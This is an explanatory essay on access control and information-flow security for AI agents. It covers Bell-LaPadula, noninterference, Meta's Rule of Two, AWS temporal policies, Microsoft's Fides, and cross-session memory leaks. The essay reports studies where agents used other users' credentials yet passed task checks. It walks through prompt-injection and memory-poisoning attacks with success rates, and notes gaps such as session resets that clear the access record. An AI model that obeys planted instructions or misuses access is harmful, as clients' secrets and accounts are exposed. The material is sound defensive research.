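Textbooks now add tranquility to the model as an explicit requirement, in two versions. Strong tranquility means that labels never change while the system is running. Weak tranquility means that labels never change in a way that violates the security policy.

Strong tranquility excludes System Z and every other leak that depends on relabelling, but it requires each subject to have the right label from the start. An agent that will need Oil Company A's board paper at four o'clock must run at [1, ⊥] all day, so it cannot write to a public file in the morning, even though it has not yet read anything confidential. The firm also cannot make a file public after the client has published its contents. McLean thought that a model with no exceptions to tranquility "would be too confining to be practical".

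Weak tranquility also excludes System Z, but it lets an agent start at [⊥, ⊥] and move up as needed. However, it means little until someone decides which label changes violate the policy. Young's definition, in the university lecture *Tranquility and BLP*, is that label changes must not violate the "spirit" of the policy. Young then asks students whether a subject's label may go up or down.

Bell's definition of weak tranquility differs from the textbook one. It covers only the labels of objects, and it allows any change that an authorised subject explicitly requests. If an authorised manager mistakenly marks the board paper as public, the change satisfies Bell's definition but violates the textbook one. A firm buying a system advertised as "weakly tranquil" should therefore ask which definition the vendor means.

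Purple Penelope, a UK government program that added labels to Windows NT, resembles Bell's version. Anderson and colleagues report that it raised the displayed security level as the user opened more sensitive material, but let the user put any label on the finished work. To lower a label, the user had to confirm the release through a channel that other programs could not imitate, and the system logged it. A malicious program could still hide secrets inside a document that the user wanted to release.

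### Why a subject's label may rise but not fall

In the lecture slides *System Z*, Sandhu compares two ways of letting subjects' labels change while objects' labels stay fixed. In the first, a subject's label can only rise, up to the user's clearance, and each time it rises, the system withdraws the subject's write access to any object whose label is now below the subject's. In the second, a subject's label can only fall, and the system withdraws read access to any object whose label is now above the subject's. Both satisfy the Basic Security Theorem, but Sandhu calls the first intuitively secure and the second intuitively insecure.

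To see why, suppose the firm's agent is cleared for Oil Company A and helps write a public newsletter, labeled [⊥, ⊥], that analysts for Oil Company B also read. In the first run, the agent raises the newsletter's label.

| State | Agent's label | Files the agent has open | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [⊥, ⊥] | Newsletter, for writing | Nothing confidential |
| 2 | [1, ⊥] | None, because the system has withdrawn write access to the newsletter | Nothing confidential |
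| 3 | [1, ⊥] | Board paper, for reading | Oil Company A's $2.4 billion limit |
| 4 | [1, ⊥] | Board paper, for reading; Oil Company A's report, for writing | Oil Company A's $2.4 billion limit |

By the time the agent learns the limit, it can no longer write to the newsletter and can use the limit only in Oil Company A's own report. The withdrawal of write access in state 2 is essential, because otherwise the agent could read the board paper and copy the limit into the newsletter, and the state would fail the *-property. Someone who watches the newsletter might notice that the agent has stopped writing and guess that it has opened something confidential. But the agent decided to open the board paper before reading any of it, so the guess reveals nothing about the paper's contents.

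In the second run, the label falls.

| State | Agent's label | Files the agent has open | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, ⊥] | Board paper, for reading | Oil Company A's $2.4 billion limit |
| 2 | [1, ⊥] | None, because the agent has closed the board paper | Oil Company A's $2.4 billion limit |
| 3 | [⊥, ⊥] | None | Oil Company A's $2.4 billion limit |
| 4 | [⊥, ⊥] | Newsletter, for writing | Oil Company A's $2.4 billion limit |

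Every state passes the tests here too. In state 4 the agent's label equals the newsletter's, so the agent can now publish the limit there without writing down.

The two runs differ in the last column, which is not part of a Bell-LaPadula state. That state records that the agent has closed the board paper, but not that the agent still has the number. Sandhu lists places where an ordinary program can keep what it read at a higher level, including RAM, the cache, the processor's registers and the program counter, which marks the program's place in its instructions. An AI agent can also keep it in its context window and saved notes.

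McLean pointed out that the *-property is too strict if programs remember nothing, because a program that has closed a secret file then has nothing left to leak. If programs do remember, letting them lower their own level is dangerous. McLean could therefore make sense of the property only by assuming that programs remember information until their level changes and then forget it. Persistent memory breaks this assumption because it is designed to keep information the agent would otherwise forget.

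Letting labels rise is safer but inconvenient. Under a high-water mark, as Anderson and colleagues describe it, every file a program creates takes on the labels of everything the program has read. If the program then reads something more sensitive, it can no longer write to its own temporary files. Most application software needs a rewrite, or at least significant changes, to cope. A later design for intelligence analysts' workstations also let the labels on information float upwards, but they either rose too far too fast or rose more slowly and failed to block some leaks.

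### Leaks through the labels and the access list

Wiping the agent's working memory before lowering its label would prevent the leak in the second run, but information can also survive in the system's own records. Rushby describes a leak in the model's standard rule for changing a subject's current level. Suppose a Trojan horse has read the board paper and is programmed to pass on the limit, which is 24 in units of $100 million, or 11000 in binary.

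1. The program picks five public files. It opens the first two for reading and leaves the other three closed, which spells out 11000. Reading down is legitimate.
2. It closes the board paper and lowers its level to [⊥, ⊥]. The two public files can stay open, because reading them is proper at either level.
3. It checks which of the five files it has open and recovers the number.
4. It writes the number into a public file.

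The message was in the list of open files, so clearing the program's memory between steps 2 and 3 would not have removed it.

Raising an object's label can also leak information. Rushby describes a program at a high level that raises some low files to a slightly higher label and leaves others alone. An accomplice cleared for that label sees which files were raised and reads the pattern as a message. In another case, a trusted program is copying one file to another with the same label. Partway through, someone raises the first file's label and adds more sensitive material, which the program then copies into the second file, which still has the lower label. A ban on relabelling files that are in use prevents the second leak but not the first.

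A subject's label can therefore rise safely if, as Sandhu requires, the labels on objects stay fixed. A memory system that also relabels notes as the agent works doesn't meet this condition, so it needs a separate check.

### What the rules are trying to achieve

The tests in the Bell-LaPadula model concern who has which file open, but the firm wants Oil Company B's analysts to learn nothing from the agent's work for Oil Company A. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined that goal directly and called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

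The definition amounts to a thought experiment. Take any sequence of actions on the system, delete every action by the first group, and run what is left from the same starting point. If the second group ever sees a different result, the first group has interfered with it. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the condition as

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a).

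Here α is a sequence of actions, a is a further action whose result someone observes, and dom(a) is the security domain, such as a clearance level, that performs a. The function purge deletes from α every action by a domain that must not affect dom(a), and test gives the result of a after the remaining actions.

The firm has to sort actions by the level at which the agent performs them to apply the definition to an agent that changes level. Sandhu similarly argues that users' inputs should not automatically count at the level of their clearance. In the falling run, deleting everything the agent did at [1, ⊥] means the agent never reads the board paper and cannot publish the limit. Oil Company B's analysts would see a different newsletter, so there was interference. In the rising run, the newsletter is the same with or without the agent's work at [1, ⊥].

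System Z also fails. Suppose an employee of Oil Company A writes the limit into the board paper and the agent then reads the paper from [⊥, ⊥]. If the employee's action is deleted, the agent sees different text in the paper.

Under strong tranquility, the Bell-LaPadula rules do achieve noninterference. Rushby proved this for systems with fixed labels and fixed access tables, under three assumptions about the software that controls access:

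- What a subject sees depends only on objects it may read.
- Any new value it writes depends only on objects it may read.
- It changes only objects it may write to.

The falling run breaks the second assumption, because the figure in the newsletter comes from a board paper that the agent is no longer allowed to read. Rushby recommends separately verifying each rule that changes a system's labels or access tables. Weak tranquility therefore has no general proof, only separate proofs for the kinds of change that have been verified.

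Sandhu notes that noninterference is generally understood not to cover timing, so a program could still signal by working faster or slower. The basic definition is also too strict to allow deliberate releases. If a trusted reviewer approves a summary of Oil Company A's plans for publication, the public sees something that depends on confidential work. Rushby modifies the definition so that confidential work may affect what the public sees only through the reviewer.

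### When a label can safely fall

Lowering a subject's label is safe if the subject can no longer access anything it learned at the higher level. Noninterference requires the subject to behave afterwards exactly as it would have if it had never worked at that level.

Bell gave an example of safely lowering objects' security labels. Soldiers on forward observation carry a computer that must not reveal its secrets if the enemy captures them. In an emergency, the computer overwrites every file and then relabels all of them as unclassified. The model represents the relabelling but not the overwriting, so this computer looks the same in the model as System Z, which leaves the secrets in the relabelled files for anyone to read.

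For an ordinary program, the same treatment means clearing its memory, cache and registers and closing every file before its label falls. For the firm's agent, it means discarding the context window and deleting every note and summary the agent made from Oil Company A's files, or putting them where the agent cannot open them at its lower label. The firm could instead end the session and start a new one at [⊥, ⊥]. Anderson and colleagues observe that the Bell-LaPadula model does not deal with creating or destroying subjects, so under its rules this would not count as a change of label. If the new session can load the old one's notes, though, the agent still has the number despite its lower label.

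## What do session-scoped rules for AI agents check?

A session-scoped rule restricts an agent's next step based on what the agent has read or done during the current session. Starting a new session is the simplest way to clear that record, and many current access rules for agents are built around sessions. *Security of AI Agents* (2024) proposed an early version, in which requests in the same session may share data and protection applies between sessions. The designer still had to decide which requests belong together and when to close the session. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have since published rules that handle these decisions differently.

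### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for developers, based on the premise that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It names three properties that an agent can have:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs, such as emails from strangers.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

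Until detection improves, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, because the assistant has to read the spam, open private mail and send a message. A developer can stop it by removing any one of them. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

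If a task needs all three properties, the agent must either work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, or start a new session, by which Meta means a fresh context window. Clearing the context makes sense for prompt injection, because a planted instruction can influence the model only while it is in the context.

An agent can also change its configuration during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with A and C and browses the web. Before opening internal systems, it disables communication and makes a one-way switch to B. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the agent's context. If the agent regained its outside connection after reading client files, an instruction on one of those pages could make it send the files out. Sandhu's rising labels follow the same order.

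The Rule of Two is more lenient than the 1998 browser rule because it lets an agent read private data and then send messages, as long as the agent has seen nothing untrustworthy.

This leniency is a problem for the advisory firm. Both oil companies' files count as "private data", so reading Oil Company B's files after Oil Company A's adds no new property. If the firm trusts its clients' documents, its agent has only properties B and C, so it can put Oil Company A's price ceiling into a report for Oil Company B without breaking the rule. Meta designed the rule against attackers and warns that satisfying it does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta also doesn't discuss saved notes, so each developer has to decide whether writing one counts as changing state.

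### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built a more detailed record into Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The agent's tool calls pass through a component called the Gateway, where a policy engine allows or denies each one. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the engine became generally available in March 2026, and developers wrote its rules in a language called Cedar. Cedar evaluates one request at a time. Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar, adds conditions about what the agent has already done, and every valid Cedar policy still works, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AWS calls rules with these conditions temporal policies.

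The engine keeps its record outside the agent's code, so the agent cannot edit it. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) states that the policies apply only to traffic through the Gateway. If the agent opens a file by another route, the record will not include it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a research design for fleets of agents, also keeps session state outside the agents' memory. It collects evidence from screens as well as tool calls, so it can detect when a phone number shown in a contacts app later appears in another app.

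AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains what the engine records. Each action can produce three kinds of event:

- A **request** event means that the engine authorised the call.
- A **response** event means that the tool returned successfully.
- An **error** event means that the engine denied the call or the tool failed.

Every event includes the action's inputs and the principal that made the request, and a response event also includes the outputs. A policy specifies the kind of event to look for and can compare that event's contents with the current request. For example, a bank can let an agent transfer money only to an account number that an earlier lookup returned, so the agent can't send money to a number the model invented.

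AWS's *Temporal policies* lists four operators. `formerly within` checks whether a matching event occurred in a given period. `since within` checks whether a condition has held since an earlier event. For example, a rule can require that no transfer has taken place since the last approval, so that each approval allows only one transfer. `count` counts matching events, and `sum` adds up the values in them.

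The advisory firm could adapt AWS's pattern for actions that exclude each other. The policy below assumes a separate tool for reading each client's files and uses an invented name for the gateway:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Files___read_oil_b",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"advisory-firm"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
        AgentCore::Action::"Files___read_oil_a"::request{
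            eventResource: resource
        }
};
```

Line by line, it works as follows:

1. `forbid` means that the engine denies any matching request, even if another policy permits it.
2. `principal` has no condition attached, so the policy covers every caller.
3. The `action` line limits the policy to requests for Oil Company B's files.
4. The `resource` line limits it to the firm's gateway.
5. `when temporal` makes the decision depend on the session's history.
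6. `formerly within 24h` searches the last 24 hours, the longest period AWS allows.
7. The next line describes the event to find, an authorised request for Oil Company A's files.
8. `eventResource: resource` requires that earlier request to have gone through the same gateway.

The firm needs a second policy with the two companies swapped, because this one blocks only one order of access. It also needs ordinary permits for both tools, since the engine denies anything that no policy permits. Together, the two temporal policies apply Brewer and Nash's read rule to one pair of competitors within a session. AWS allows 25 temporal policies per engine, enough for 12 pairs written this way.

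If the policies looked for `response` events instead of `request` events, an agent that asked for both companies' files at the same moment could get both, because neither tool would have returned when the engine checked. InfoQ describes the same problem with money transfers. Under a $5,000 cap, three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all go through if the policy adds up responses, but the third fails if it adds up requests. Looking for requests has a smaller drawback. An authorised read that then fails still counts, so the agent can lose access to Oil Company B's files without having seen Oil Company A's.

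AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a healthcare agent that can read patient records and send messages to outside notification systems. Once the agent opens a patient's chart, the policy engine denies every external call for the rest of the session. The agent can still send notifications in sessions where it never accesses patient data. The rule holds even if someone manipulates the agent's prompts mid-session, but it also blocks harmless messages, because the engine checks only whether the agent has read a chart, not what the message contains.

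Rules that depend on an agent's history have two drawbacks. InfoQ reports that temporal conditions do not work with the automated reasoning tools that can analyse Cedar policies, so a firm loses a way to check its rules in advance. The event log also contains the inputs and outputs of tool calls, which for the advisory firm would include client data, so the log needs its own retention policy and protection.

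### How an AgentCore session starts and ends

An AgentCore policy session consists of the requests that share a session ID. The calling application creates the ID and sends it to the Gateway, which combines it with the caller's authenticated identity. Two analysts who use the same ID therefore have separate histories. If the firm turns authentication off, everyone who uses the same ID shares one history.

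AWS compares four ways to assign session IDs:

| Scope | When the application creates an ID | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Per conversation | For each new conversation | AWS recommends this as a starting point |
| Per task | For each job, such as one report | Restrictions follow the job, but the application must track which requests belong to it |
| Per user | Once for each user | Restrictions carry over between conversations, including unrelated ones |
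| Per request | For every request | The engine has no history to check |

None of these would have prevented the leak in the gas field example. Per-user sessions come closest, but Thursday's request came from a different analyst, three days after the first.

A session expires after 24 hours without activity, and the application cannot close it earlier. AWS also says that the service deletes each event after 24 hours, even in an active session. The firm's restriction can therefore lapse during a conversation that lasts longer than that. An agent that read Oil Company A's board paper at nine on Monday could open Oil Company B's files at ten on Tuesday, with the board paper still in its context.

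Adding or updating a temporal policy also clears the record, because the service ends every active session on that engine. The next request with an old session ID produces an error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS says this is because the old events no longer match the new rules. But an administrator who tightens a rule at noon then erases the record of what every agent read that morning. If the application continues the conversation under a new ID, the agent still has the text of the files, but the restriction that came from reading them no longer applies. The firm should make its application discard the context when the session ends.

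Meta's definition avoids this mismatch because the session and context window end together. In AgentCore, the application controls both and has to keep them aligned.

The largest gap is that a caller can reset the record by starting a new session. AWS's documentation warns that, for this reason, a limit on the number of calls per session is ["not a security control against a determined caller"](AWS). A new session would also clear the history that the firm's competitor rule checks. The "caller" here is the application or its user. The model doesn't normally choose the session ID, and a signed token protects the ID as a request moves between AgentCore components. Under the per-conversation scope, even an analyst with no bad intentions would reset the record by opening a new chat.

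Zhou and Zhang describe a similarly designed research system, Bounded Agents, which uses session history and budgets to reject prohibited combinations of actions. They note that its guarantee depends on the system deciding on one request at a time. AgentCore likewise allows only one authorisation request at a time per session, which is one reason AWS advises developers to keep sessions narrow.

### Labels that build up in Fides

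*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft research system that tracks labels on the data an agent has read instead of a list of its actions. Fides gives each message and tool result two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be as simple as public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data.

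The context's label is the least upper bound of the labels on all its messages. One untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read every item may read the combination. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read Oil Company A's board paper, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read Bank A's loan file, then only Ben and Carla may read a context that contains both.

| What the agent has just read | Integrity of the context | Who may read what the agent writes |
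|---|---|---|
| The analyst's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Oil Company A's board paper | Trusted | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| Bank A's loan file | Trusted | Ben and Carla |
| A public web page | Untrusted | Ben and Carla |

Fides checks these labels before each tool call. One of the paper's two example policies denies consequential actions, such as making a payment, if untrusted material could have influenced them. The other denies a message unless every recipient may read the data in it. After the agent has read the loan file, it cannot email Ana any draft it writes, even one only about the oil company. Fides cannot precisely track which parts of the context influenced the draft, so it treats the draft as influenced by all of them.

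The two example policies let the agent read both oil companies' files and restrict what it sends afterwards, whereas a Chinese Wall would block the second read. If nobody is on both companies' lists, the agent cannot email its conclusions to anyone. By default, however, Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential and check only tool calls, so an analyst for Oil Company B could ask the agent what it had read. They also let a developer check replies, which the advisory firm would need to do.

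A context label quickly becomes restrictive, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with tracking labels through a language model. Fides reduces the problem by storing any tool result that would raise the context's label as a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, for example to send three emails to a colleague without reading them.

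If the model needs information from a variable, it can inspect the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label for the rest of the run. Alternatively, it can query a separate, isolated model that has no tools and must respond in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so a policy may allow it where it would reject free text. One bit could still matter for a confidential bid, such as the answer to "Is the limit above $2.3 billion?", and a series of such questions would reveal the exact figure.

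The guarantee is also weaker than Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. Fides blocks direct flows of secret data, but someone watching which tools the agent calls may still infer something from its choices. Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially ban public actions after any call that might read a secret. AWS's healthcare rule imposes roughly that ban.

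The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injection attacks. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack, but every design they tested let some through when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the o1 reasoning model. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced performance by 6.3%. Both models are now old, but the protection comes from the policy checks and doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

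Microsoft has since added Fides to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. One report contains a planted instruction to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The framework lets the agent read the file, but this makes the context private, so the framework blocks the comment. It can also be set to ask a person for approval instead.

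Developers have to label their data sources for this to work. At launch, the framework treated unlabelled tool results as trusted and public. Microsoft now documents the default as untrusted and public, and calls it secure. The new default protects better against prompt injection, but it doesn't protect confidential data. If the advisory firm forgets to label Oil Company A's board paper, the framework will let the agent send it anywhere that accepts public data.

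In Fides, the design by Costa and colleagues, the context label can only rise within a run, but the next run doesn't inherit it. A run ends by returning a final reply with its label, and the next run starts with its own system and user messages, which are trusted and public by default. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes labels that stay with stored memory, describes Fides as erasing its label state between runs.

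Microsoft is also considering whether to relax labels during a run, for example when the system summarizes the context. That would make long tasks easier, but the summary may still contain the information that made the label necessary.

### One conversation under each rule

Suppose the whole gas field example takes place in one conversation on Monday. The agent reads Oil Company A's board paper, and the analyst then asks it to open Oil Company B's files and email that company a suggested bid. The AgentCore policy denies access to Oil Company B's files. Fides can let the agent read them, but it blocks the email because the recipients are not allowed to read Oil Company A's data. The Rule of Two permits everything if the firm trusts all the documents.

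For this task, the AgentCore policy best fits the firm's promise to its clients because it prevents the agent from combining the two companies' information. Fides is more useful when an agent needs to read material that it must not pass on. Neither relies on the model to detect a problem, so both refuse the same actions even if the model makes a mistake or has been manipulated. The Rule of Two is easier to adopt because a developer can apply it when choosing an agent's tools, without labelling any data.

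| Rule | What counts | Who defines the session | When the record ends | How it treats memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents Rule of Two | Which of the three properties the agent has in the session | The developer, who must provide a fresh context window for a new session | With the context window | It does not mention stored notes |
| AgentCore temporal policies | Requests, responses and errors at the Gateway | The calling application, through the session ID | After 24 idle hours, a new ID or a policy change; single events expire after 24 hours | Opening a note counts only if the call passes through the Gateway and a policy covers it |
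| Fides | The combined label of everything in the context | The application that starts the run | When the run returns its reply | A new run starts as trusted and public unless the developer chooses another label |

Of these rules, Fides comes closest to meeting Sandhu's condition on starting labels, because of the exception listed for it in the last column. That exception would help on Thursday only if another part of the system had kept Oil Company A's label with Monday's note.

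## How does memory carry restricted information past a session boundary?

An agent can break the Chinese Wall across sessions even if it complies within each one. This can happen if the advisory firm enforces Brewer and Nash's read rule within each session and clears the access record when the session ends, but keeps the agent's saved summaries in a store that every later session can load.

| Step | Access record | Saved memory | Whose information is in the context |
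|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 starts | Empty | Empty | Nobody's |
| The agent reads Oil Company A's board paper | Oil Company A | Empty | Oil Company A's |
| It saves a summary of the paper | Oil Company A | Summary | Oil Company A's |
| Session 1 ends and the system clears the record | Empty | Summary | Nobody's |
| Session 2 starts and loads the summary | Empty | Summary | Oil Company A's |
| The agent opens Oil Company B's drilling plan | Oil Company B | Summary | Both oil companies' |

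When the agent asks for the drilling plan, its record is empty, so the system has to grant the request. Neither session opened both competitors' files, so an auditor checking each session separately would find nothing wrong. Yet the last context contains information from both oil companies, which the read rule is supposed to prevent.

The order of the last two steps doesn't matter. If session 2 opens the drilling plan first and loads the summary afterwards, both still end up in one context. A system that checks only requests for client files will miss the problem, because the agent can also get client information by loading memory.

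### A lowered label or a forgotten object

One explanation is that the reset lowers the agent's label but leaves its memory in place. In Sandhu's notation, the agent ends session 1 at [1, ⊥] and begins session 2 at [⊥, ⊥]. As the debate over tranquility showed, lowering the label is safe only if the agent can no longer reach anything it learned at the higher label. Discarding the context removes one copy of that information, but another copy remains in the summary.

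Starting a session at a low label can be safe, and Sandhu's users do it whenever they log in to write a public document. Their own high-water mark stays at [1, ⊥], so they can't open Oil Company B's files in any session, and the labels on files stop a low session from reading Oil Company A's material. The firm lacks both protections because its reset erases the high-water mark and its memory store has no labels.

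The other diagnosis is that the firm applied its rules to client files and overlooked memory, which an agent also reads and writes. If the summary counts as an object, Brewer and Nash's write rule applies to it as it does to Monday's note about the gas field. Session 1 can save the summary in Oil Company A's dataset but not in a shared store, and if session 2 loads it from there, session 2 can't access the drilling plan.

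*Who Remembers What?* (2026), which studies agents that share memory between users, similarly requires private information to stay out of any store open to other users. It plants private facts in neutrally named files that an agent may come across during unrelated work. It then checks for those facts in the memory-writing component's input, the user's own store, and other users' stores.

The diagnoses suggest different repairs. A firm worried about the lowered label would keep the access record between sessions. If the forgotten object is the concern, the firm would label its memory and could still let the record reset, because loading the summary would put Oil Company A back in the record.

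### What a new session's record must contain

Either repair works if it meets the following condition. The condition is derived here from Brewer and Nash's proof and Sandhu's footnote about users who arrive with a clean slate, and neither paper states it in this form.

A session's starting record must cover the sources of all the memory that the session can load.

Let M be the set of memory items that the session can load. For an item m, src(m) is the set of companies whose unsanitized information went into m, directly or through other items. R₀ is the set of companies in the record when the session starts. The condition is

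R₀ ⊇ ⋃ src(m), taken over every m in M.

If the system also enforces the read rule during the session, this is enough to keep competitors' information apart:

1. A company's information can enter the context through a memory item or through a file that the agent opens.
2. If it comes from memory, the company was in the record from the start, by the condition.
3. If it comes from a file, the system adds the company to the record when it grants the request.
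4. The record therefore includes every company whose information is in the context.
5. The read rule never adds a competitor of a company already in the record. If the starting record contains no two competitors, the record never will, and neither will the context.

Step 1 assumes that the user doesn't paste confidential text into the conversation. Step 5 requires the initial record to satisfy the read rule, a premise that Capozucca and colleagues found missing from Brewer and Nash's theorem. A store with notes on both oil companies doesn't meet this requirement. The firm then has to give the session fewer of the stored notes, because shortening the record would only hide the conflict.

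The condition also can't be weakened much. If the starting record omits Oil Company A, and nothing else in it bars Oil Company B, the agent can access Oil Company B's data as it did in the two-session example.

A system that checks every load can use a narrower version, which starts with an empty record, adds an item's sources when the session opens the item, and refuses any load that would put competitors' information in the same session. This is Sharifi's procedure applied to notes. The procedure doesn't suit a system that loads memory automatically, such as Amazon Bedrock Agents. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a language model summarises each session when it ends, and the system adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days. AgentCore deletes the events that its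 temporal policies rely on after 24 hours, so a firm that combined the two could keep a summary for almost a year after losing the record of what the agent had read.

The summarising model also receives its own earlier summaries, so a price from Monday's board paper can pass into Tuesday's summary and then into Wednesday's, although only Monday's session opened the file. The default prompt makes this more likely because it includes the instruction "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation". Therefore, src(m) has to include indirect sources.

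The firm also needs to know what the memory contains, which may be difficult with a commercial assistant. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers created fictional users with 83 kinds of personal detail, mentioned these details in ordinary conversations, and later asked about each one. After they deleted the chat history but kept the persistent memory, Gemini's and Copilot's visible memory showed none of the details, but Gemini still revealed 30% of them and Copilot 35% in response to specific questions. A firm that based its starting record on the visible memory would therefore start with an empty record.

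### Restricted items in the context

The two-session example shows that a leak is possible, but not how often leaks happen or what effects they have. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents that store several users' passwords in one memory, and it separates three stages: another user's password reaches the prompt, the agent uses it, and the other user's account changes.

For company secrets, exposure means restricted information enters the agent's context, influence means it changes the agent's decision, and disclosure means it reaches someone who should not have it. On Thursday, opening the note exposed Oil Company A's $2.4 billion price ceiling, and the $2.5 billion offer showed that it had influenced the agent's decision. A report that quoted the ceiling to Oil Company B would disclose it.

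In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) measured exposure in 10,000 computer-generated histories. In each one, a personal assistant talks with its owner and other people, in private and in groups, and keeps what it learns in one memory. A fact's audience is everyone who was present when it came up. The fact is forbidden in a later conversation if anyone there is outside that audience.

Liu's comparison system used unscoped retrieval, which picks the memory items that best match a question without considering who is present. It put forbidden items into 82,266 of 100,000 contexts, with an average of about 2.7 in each affected context. Systems that checked audiences before assembling the context put no forbidden items in.

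The 82% figure partly reflects how Liu built the histories. They included up to eight similar facts about other people, which a word-matching search easily picks up. Liu therefore claims the result only for this generator, not as the rate in real use. Still, the advisory firm's memory would have much the same structure, since both oil companies have gas fields, bids and drilling plans.

Exposure rarely led the model to give another person's fact in place of the right one. This happened in only 7 of 9,984 answers under unscoped retrieval. The count excludes answers that concern the right client but still depend on a rival's secret, as the $2.5 billion offer did.

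Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, another experiment with synthetic users, which traced leaks between users to the same cause. A search over everyone's pooled memories returned entries that belonged to someone else.

### One client's goals in another's decisions

In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026) tested whether information about one client changes what a model decides for another. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small, openly available model, advised two clients with opposite goals, for example one that needed its cash within 30 days and one that wanted to lock it up for growth. The clients took turns, and all their turns went through one reused model cache, which keeps the numbers the model computed while reading earlier text.

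The researchers then had the model choose for one client at a time. The model could pick an option that suited that client, one that suited the other client, or a compromise. They counted only cases in which the model had chosen correctly when it saw only that client's context.

The model deviated from the current client's goal in 22.0% of 150 eligible decisions. It picked the other client's option in 11.3% of decisions and the compromise in 10.7%. Because the sample is small, the deviation rate is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 16.1% to 29.3%).

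To test whether the other client's goals were responsible, the researchers set parts of the cache that held those goals to zero and repeated the decisions. In this larger set of 640 decisions, the model had originally failed to choose the current client's option 166 times. One version of the change corrected 23 of these failures and made none of the correct choices wrong. Zeroing the current client's goals in the same way pushed the model away from that client. The other client's cached goals therefore affected decisions, but the change left 143 failures uncorrected.

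Turning off cache reuse would not solve the problem, because the model also favoured the wrong client when it reread the whole conversation as text. For decisions late in the conversation, it picked the wrong client's option 7.7% of the time when advising one client and 15.8% when advising the other. The researchers warn against comparing these rates directly with the cache results, because the two set-ups format the text differently.

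The experiment used one model and 20 invented market scenarios, with both clients' turns in one continuous conversation. It therefore does not test separate sessions with saved notes, but it shows what can happen when stored state crosses from one client's work to another's. It also shows that information can influence an agent's work without being disclosed, since neither client received the other's information. A firm that searched its agent's reports for leaked text would find nothing, even if the advice served the wrong client.

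Memory can also influence how an agent uses its tools. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, agents used another user's credentials mainly when memory held none for the current user and only one other set, worded as if it belonged to the current user. When the current user's own credentials were also in memory, misuse nearly disappeared. In 29 runs, the agent used someone else's access token and still passed the task's official check, so a test that measures only task completion would count these runs as successes.

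### Instructions that wait in memory

Planted instructions can cross a session boundary the same way secrets can, and a rule that checks only the current session for untrusted input will miss them.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this on six models with documents such as news articles and legal filings, each containing text meant to make the assistant store a false memory about its user. They measured three stages separately. The results below are for memories meant to change how an agent uses tools or carries out tasks, when the later task concerned a related subject.

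| Stage | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores the false memory | 91.5% | 88.5% | 6.5% |
| The system loads it in a later session | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| The agent acts on it once loaded | 79% | 80% | 60% |

The last row is easy to misread because, as Lin and colleagues warn, a rate measured only after an earlier stage has succeeded is not the success rate of the whole attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the false memories once they were in its context, but it had stored so few that multiplying the rates for storing, loading and acting gives about 4%. Across all six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report overall rates of 3% to 66% for related tasks and 5% or lower for unrelated ones. In the unrelated tasks, the system loaded the false memory only 13% to 18% of the time, and the agent acted on a loaded memory at most 17% of the time.

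These tests took place in a simulated environment, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Both assistants stored the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, this figure shows that real products are vulnerable but doesn't measure how vulnerable they are.

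Leong (2026), in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, isolated the role of memory more strictly. Each run had four sessions, and only the memory database carried over between them. In the first session, the agent saved a false company policy from a document. In the fourth, it drafted a routine email, and the attack succeeded if the agent sent confidential material to an outsider.

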